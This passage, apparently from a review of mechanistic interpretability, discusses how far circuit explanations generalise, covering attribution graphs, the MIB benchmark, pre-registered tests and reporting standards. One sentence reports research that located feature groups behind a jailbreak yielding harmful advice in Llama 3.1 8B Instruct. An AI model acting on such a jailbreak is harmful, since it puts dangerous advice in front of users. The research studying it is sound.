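The method also needs a known mechanism to start from. The multiple-choice exam covers subjects from algebra to international law, but Huang and colleagues knew only the mechanism for handling the answer format. On familiar exam questions, the model's own confidence predicted better than the method, with an AUC of 0.810 against 0.785. Huang and colleagues chose shifts that reduced the model's accuracy, so the AUCs may not hold for shifts that hardly affect it.

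### Explanations of a single prompt

Other explanations are meant to cover only one prompt. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that introduced *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt.

To draw one, researchers first build a *replacement model*, in which transcoders stand in for the MLP layers. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) sets out, the nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the candidate next tokens and the features active on this prompt:

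active features = all (layer, position, feature) with activation above 0.

Each edge's weight measures how much one node contributes to another. The method fixes the attention weights at their values on this prompt, which makes the contributions easy to add up.

Each prompt has its own attribution graph because different prompts activate different features and produce different attention weights. A graph omits features that are inactive on its prompt, just as a circuit search misses attention heads that are inactive on the prompts it uses. A graph can therefore accurately describe how the model processes one prompt without supporting any prediction about another. Anthropic's researchers presented their graphs as case studies and did not claim that the mechanisms were general.

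Extending the claim has been slow partly because people had to sort each graph's many features into meaningful groups by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to do the sorting. They tested it on 100 prompts that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In 97 of them, the language model found a group of features for the intermediate step (Texas, in this example).

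This is good evidence that the intermediate step recurs across prompts of this type. It is weaker evidence for any single graph, because Patel and colleagues drew a new one for each prompt. The groups could contain different features from one prompt to the next, or connect to the answer in different ways, and still count as successes. The three failures are also hard to interpret, because either the model or the labelling could have caused them.

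They also annotated 1,000 graphs for prompts from Wikipedia and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review. This extends the method to ordinary text, but to find hypotheses rather than test them.

Interventions test explanations more directly. Arora and colleagues automatically grouped the features in attribution graphs from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found groups responsible for a jailbreak that produces harmful advice, and could steer the model's behaviour with them. To test such a group across prompts, researchers could choose its features using one prompt, predict the effect of suppressing them on other prompts, and compare the result with suppressing equally active features from outside the group.

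## How the reach of an explanation should be reported

Other people benefit from tests like these only if they know which inputs each test covered, but interpretability researchers have no agreed way of reporting this. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) called the field's standards for judging explanations ad hoc, and they still largely are. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give an example of the consequences. Two peer-reviewed studies explained the same behaviour in contradictory ways, and it took a third study to show that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare.

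Lan and colleagues want the field to develop guidelines gradually, on a public platform that collects replications and negative results. Their early suggestions include testing on held-out distributions, using random or complete slices of the data, and reporting cases where an explanation fails. They advise against a definitive checklist, because passing one can create a false sense of rigour.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers they chose had a section on them, and two people who coded a sample of 30 found the same gap. Lin and Liu propose that researchers list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For a claim about reach, the obvious assumption to list is that the model handles new inputs with the same components.

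### What the shared benchmark covers

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, standardises several choices that researchers otherwise make themselves. It has four tasks: name completion, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each task has training prompts for finding a circuit, validation prompts for tuning the method, and a public test set. To appear on the leaderboard, researchers upload their circuits, and MIB scores them on a private test set.

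Every prompt also has a fixed counterfactual partner, which supplies the replacement values for ablation. Two groups therefore can't get different scores for the same circuit by choosing different partners, but the scores apply only to MIB's choice. In GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching found name-completion circuits with an average distance from the model of 0.03 when the search used counterfactual partners and 0.28 when it used mean ablation. Random circuits had a distance of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference, partly because MIB's evaluation also uses counterfactual partners.

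| Kind of generalisation | What MIB tests |
|---|---|
| New prompts of the same kind | All four tasks have test sets |
| New content | The private name-completion set has names and objects that appear in no public training or test prompt |
| New wording | Arithmetic problems come in six wordings, but a good average over these does not show that a circuit would handle a seventh |
| Greater difficulty | Easy and hard science questions have separate scores, so no circuit has to transfer between them |
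| Another model | Each circuit belongs to one model |

MIB mainly tests discovery methods. A method that does well on several tasks and models will probably find good circuits elsewhere, but each circuit it finds may work only on its own task.

MIB also reports how often each model answers correctly, which helps identify tasks where there is little to explain. GPT-2 small gets 92% of the public name-completion prompts right and almost none of the additions. A second track of the benchmark is about locating single variables, such as the carried 1 in a sum. This track excludes every example the model gets wrong, so a high score can't show whether an explanation covers the model's mistakes.

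### The generalisation gap as a rating

Mechanistic Validity (2026), the online framework that defines the generalisation gap, addresses reach more directly but has less standing. Its website names no author or institution, and there appears to be no published paper behind it. The framework divides the evidence for a circuit into five types of validity:

- construct: whether the circuit corresponds to a coherent concept;
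- measurement: whether the instruments are reliable;
- internal: whether the components really carry out the computation;
- external: whether the claim extends beyond the tested conditions;
- interpretive: whether the evidence supports the story told about the circuit.

Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has yet satisfied all five types of validity, and lists generalising from a single set of prompts among the field's common errors.

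The framework splits the generalisation gap into three parts:

gap = gap from prompts + gap from search settings + gap from method.

The parts add up only if they don't interact, and changing the ablation method could easily have a larger effect on new prompts than on old ones.

Mechanistic Validity also rates the size of the gap. A circuit is "robust" if the gap is below 5%, moderately overfitted if it is from 5% to 15%, and "fragile" if it is above 25%. The framework doesn't label gaps between 15% and 25% or justify the cut-offs. The ratings also don't account for overshoot. On prompts that mention the answer three times, the name-completion circuit's ratio rises from 0.895 to 2.586, a gap of −1.69, which is below 5% and so counts as "robust" if the scale is read literally.

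Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies the framework to the same circuit. It rates the circuit's external validity as weak and points out that Wang and colleagues tested templates but made claims about the task in general. Both criticisms are fair, but some of the case study's figures are wrong, so the framework's questions are more useful than its published ratings. In places the case study treats the 87% score as the performance lost when researchers ablate the circuit, but the score is the share of performance that remains when they ablate everything else.

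### Fixing the claim before the test

Some researchers decide in advance what would count as success. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), Shan, an independent researcher, tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handles operations such as "next" and "previous" in the same way for different kinds of symbols. One experiment worked as follows:

1. Record the model's hidden state when the prompt asks for the number before 3.
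2. Subtract its hidden state when the prompt asks for the number after 3.
3. Add the difference to its hidden state when the prompt asks for the letter after "i".

If the difference carries the operation, the model's answer should move from "j" towards "h".

The 36 candidate claims covered every combination of two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six ordered pairs of operations. Shan fixed the candidates, controls and conditions for success before seeing the confirmation data, then judged the two datasets separately.

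| | Construction data | Confirmation data |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 36 | 36 |
| Model accurate enough for a test | 12 | 6 |
| Passed | 5 | 3 |

Only one candidate passed on both the construction data and the confirmation data. Of the other four that passed on the construction data, two had effects that were not significant after correction for 36 tests. For the remaining two, the model no longer did the task accurately enough to test. Two candidates passed only on the confirmation data, and Shan doesn't count them as findings.

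The paper also contains a table of permitted and prohibited wording. It permits a claim about one candidate, one prompt wording, one version of the model and two adjacent layers, but not claims about other models or about all symbols and operations. It also lists some questions as untested, such as whether the effects obey the algebra of the operations.

Even the permitted claim should be stated carefully. For the successful candidate, both datasets cover all 16 symbols in each set, so the confirmation data did not test new symbols. Adding the difference produced about 55% of the full change in the model's preference, but adding a difference taken from the wrong pair of operations produced about 29%. Shan repeated the analysis with different software and got the same numbers, which checks the code but does not test the claim on new data. The plan is in a private record, so outsiders can't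 confirm when Shan wrote it.

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a broader version of this procedure. Researchers would register a prediction before generating the test data, test it on models they had not examined, intervene on the mechanism, and then test the prediction outside the original distribution.

### Limits that software can check

Shan's table is written for people. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, attach limits to a claim in a form that software can check. In their system, ARATest, each claim has a *kind*, such as "A exceeds B", and a *domain*, which lists the quantities to compare, the cases covered and the rule for deciding each case. For claims about every case, the software then tests whether

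for all cases x in the domain: the stated relation holds on x.

One example is the claim that a measure called LCA distance predicts image classifiers' accuracy on shifted data better than ordinary accuracy does. The claim covers four named datasets, and the published correlations support it on all four. On a fifth, ImageNet-v2, ordinary accuracy is a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.58 for LCA distance.

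ARATest gives the verdict "documented boundary" because the claim explicitly excludes ImageNet-v2. If the claim had covered shifted datasets in general, the verdict would have been unfavourable. ImageNet-v2, the fifth dataset, is a counterexample outside the claim's domain, although He and colleagues use the word "counterexample" only for failures inside the domain.

Of 243 claims from 33 structured research records, only 54 got a declaration that was faithful to the claim and fully matched to evidence. ARATest reached a verdict on 40 of these and found violations in eight. Two of the eight exposed errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed, and four came from mistakes in the records.

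A single new failure can refute a claim about every case, even if the claim passed earlier tests, so a report that it passed needs to include the cases tested.

ARATest has no test for generalisation yet, and He and colleagues say that their catalogue doesn't cover mechanistic analyses. Researchers could still borrow the format, for example by declaring that a circuit's *f* stays between 0.8 and 1.2 on each named test set. The upper limit would detect overshoot, which Mechanistic Validity's ratings don't.

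### From one model to another

If an explanation is tested on ten thousand prompts but only one model, success gives little evidence about other models, because every test used the same weights. Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A change to any of these can change how the model does a task.

It is also unclear what would count as the same mechanism in another model. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Even if one trained GPT-2 small again on the same data, there would be no reason to expect head 9.9 to be a name mover. Trott proposes five axes along which a claim might carry over instead. Applied to the name movers, they would give claims like these:

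| Axis | Claim to test in another model |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some heads copy the name that is not repeated |
| Developmental | These heads appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in the last third of the layers |
| Relational | They depend on earlier heads that detect repeated names |
| Configurational | Their weights occupy a similar region of weight space |

Trott considers function the minimum requirement for saying that two mechanisms correspond, and treats the other axes as additional evidence. Mechanisms can match more closely on one axis than on another. For example, the previous-token heads described earlier developed similarly in different training runs, but their locations were less consistent. Trott measured only where those heads attend, not how they affect the output, so that study does not test the functional axis.

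One objection is that automated circuit discovery will make such a theory unnecessary, since researchers could search each new model. Trott replies that researchers would still need terms for comparing the results. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) work on a formal definition of when two models share an interpretation. They note that the field still lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation.

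### A reporting record

None of these proposals covers everything a reader needs to judge the reach of an explanation. The record below combines parts of them with lessons from the failures in earlier sections. It is not an existing standard, and "added" marks the parts that none of the proposals requires.

The entry for discovery data has to include the ablation experiments that found the circuit as well as the prompts. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) warns that validation becomes circular when researchers reuse those experiments. Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory* page explains that scores need intervals because one can't otherwise tell whether circuits that score 0.48 and 0.52 really differ.

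| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Declared domain | The inputs covered and how researchers generated them | He and colleagues; the method of generation is added |
| Discovery and selection data | Every prompt and experiment that influenced the circuit, including its size | Mueller and colleagues' separate datasets |
| Duplicates | How many the researchers removed, and how many distinct templates remain | Added, because of Somani's repeated templates |
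| Fresh test | The number of independent prompts, the score and its interval | Mechanistic Validity for the interval; the number is added |
| Outside-domain tests | A separate score for each, with the change in the inputs | Lan and colleagues for the tests; separate scores are added |
| Worst case | The worst result beside the average, and how researchers looked for it | Added, because of the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found |
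| Ablation | The replacement values, and whether the test keeps whole components or selected edges | Mueller and colleagues; *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
| Model's own accuracy | Accuracy on each test set, and the circuit's agreement with the model's right and wrong answers | Mueller and colleagues for accuracy; separate agreement is added |
| Known counterexamples | Each failure, and whether it is inside or outside the domain | Lan and colleagues; He and colleagues |
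| What is not claimed | Extensions that are untested or unsupported, including other models | Shan |

A claim about particular edges also needs evidence from repeated searches. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three independent searches and keeping only the edges that most of them find.

### The record for name completion

Researchers have tested the circuit of Wang and colleagues often enough to fill in most of this record.

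| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Declared domain | No precise statement. The evidence covers prompts from 15 templates with two names, one of them repeated |
| Discovery and selection data | Prompts from these templates, with the same metric and type of ablation as in the published test |
| Duplicates | No count, but all the prompts share the 15 templates |
| Fresh test | On 26,000 prompts, the circuit reproduced 32 of the model's 225 errors, or 14% (95% interval about 10–19%) |
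| Outside-domain tests | Answer mentioned twice: ratio of 1.285. Answer mentioned three times: ratio of 2.586 |
| Worst case | With matched partners, a KL divergence of 8.83, against an average of 0.59 |
| Ablation | Heads kept only at specified words. *f* is 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation |
| Model's own accuracy | It prefers the right name on 99.3% of the original prompts |
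| Known counterexamples | Inside the domain: some prompts with "had a lot of fun", and most of the model's errors. Outside: prompts that repeat both names |
| What is not claimed | That the circuit is unique, or that it covers other models, ordinary text or prompts with more than two names |

The interval in the fresh test is probably too narrow, because many of the 225 errors will share a template.

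The accuracy entry also depends on how researchers measure accuracy. The 99.3% comes from comparing only the scores of the two names. MIB reports 92% for the same model, but it uses different prompts and counts an answer as correct only if the right name scores highest in the model's whole vocabulary.

Given this record, one could write: "In GPT-2 small, with mean ablation, 26 heads at specified positions recover 87% of the average logit difference on prompts built from 15 templates, each of which repeats one of two names. These heads reproduce few of the model's errors on such prompts." The evidence does not support the shorter claim that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by removing repeated names.

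### Costs of stricter reporting

Fresh tests are hard to keep in supply because researchers can use each one only once before it becomes development data. If the prompts come from templates, replacing a test may only require running the generator again. But when the failures of interest are rare, the generator has to produce many prompts. Finding 225 errors by GPT-2 small took 26,000 prompts, and a second test of the same size would need about as many again. Natural data are harder to replace. MIB's science questions come from a fixed collection of about 7,500, and once researchers have tuned their methods on these, they cannot generate more from the same source.

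A private test set slows this process but doesn't stop it, because researchers can still adjust their methods after seeing a leaderboard score. Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that had received little or no study of this kind, partly because repeated work on the same tasks can produce methods that suit only those tasks.

No set of outside-domain tests can cover everything. A circuit that handles new names might fail on longer sentences, other languages or misspellings. Researchers can also choose easy tests, while a determined critic can nearly always find a failure. It would help to announce the tests in advance and base them on the explanation itself, as with the prompts that the name-completion algorithm should not solve. The tests should also suit the explanation's intended use. For example, someone who wants to monitor a model's answers to customers needs tests on customers' messages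 more than tests on rare sentence forms.

A long list of requirements can also discourage useful work. Mechanistic Validity has about 27 criteria and reports that no published circuit has reached its top rating. Such a list can show where evidence is missing, but making it a condition of publication would be unreasonable. Lan and colleagues suggest minimal requirements that change as the field learns, which seems more realistic.

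The most serious objection is that strict limits can hide approximate explanations that are still useful. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on prompts that repeat both names, they found all 26 of the original heads again. If the record contained only the failed faithfulness scores, readers might miss this and start their own search from scratch. Recording each claim separately solves this problem, because the claim that these heads matter can have a wider domain than the claim that this circuit reproduces the model's preferences.

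Researchers can also label an extension as a hypothesis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends this for a related case, in which scientists use a model's mechanisms to form hypotheses about the subject it was trained on. The scientists still have to test those hypotheses independently. How accurate an approximate explanation must be depends on its use. A circuit with a ratio of 1.285 may be good enough for choosing which heads to examine next, but it would predict the model's mistakes poorly.
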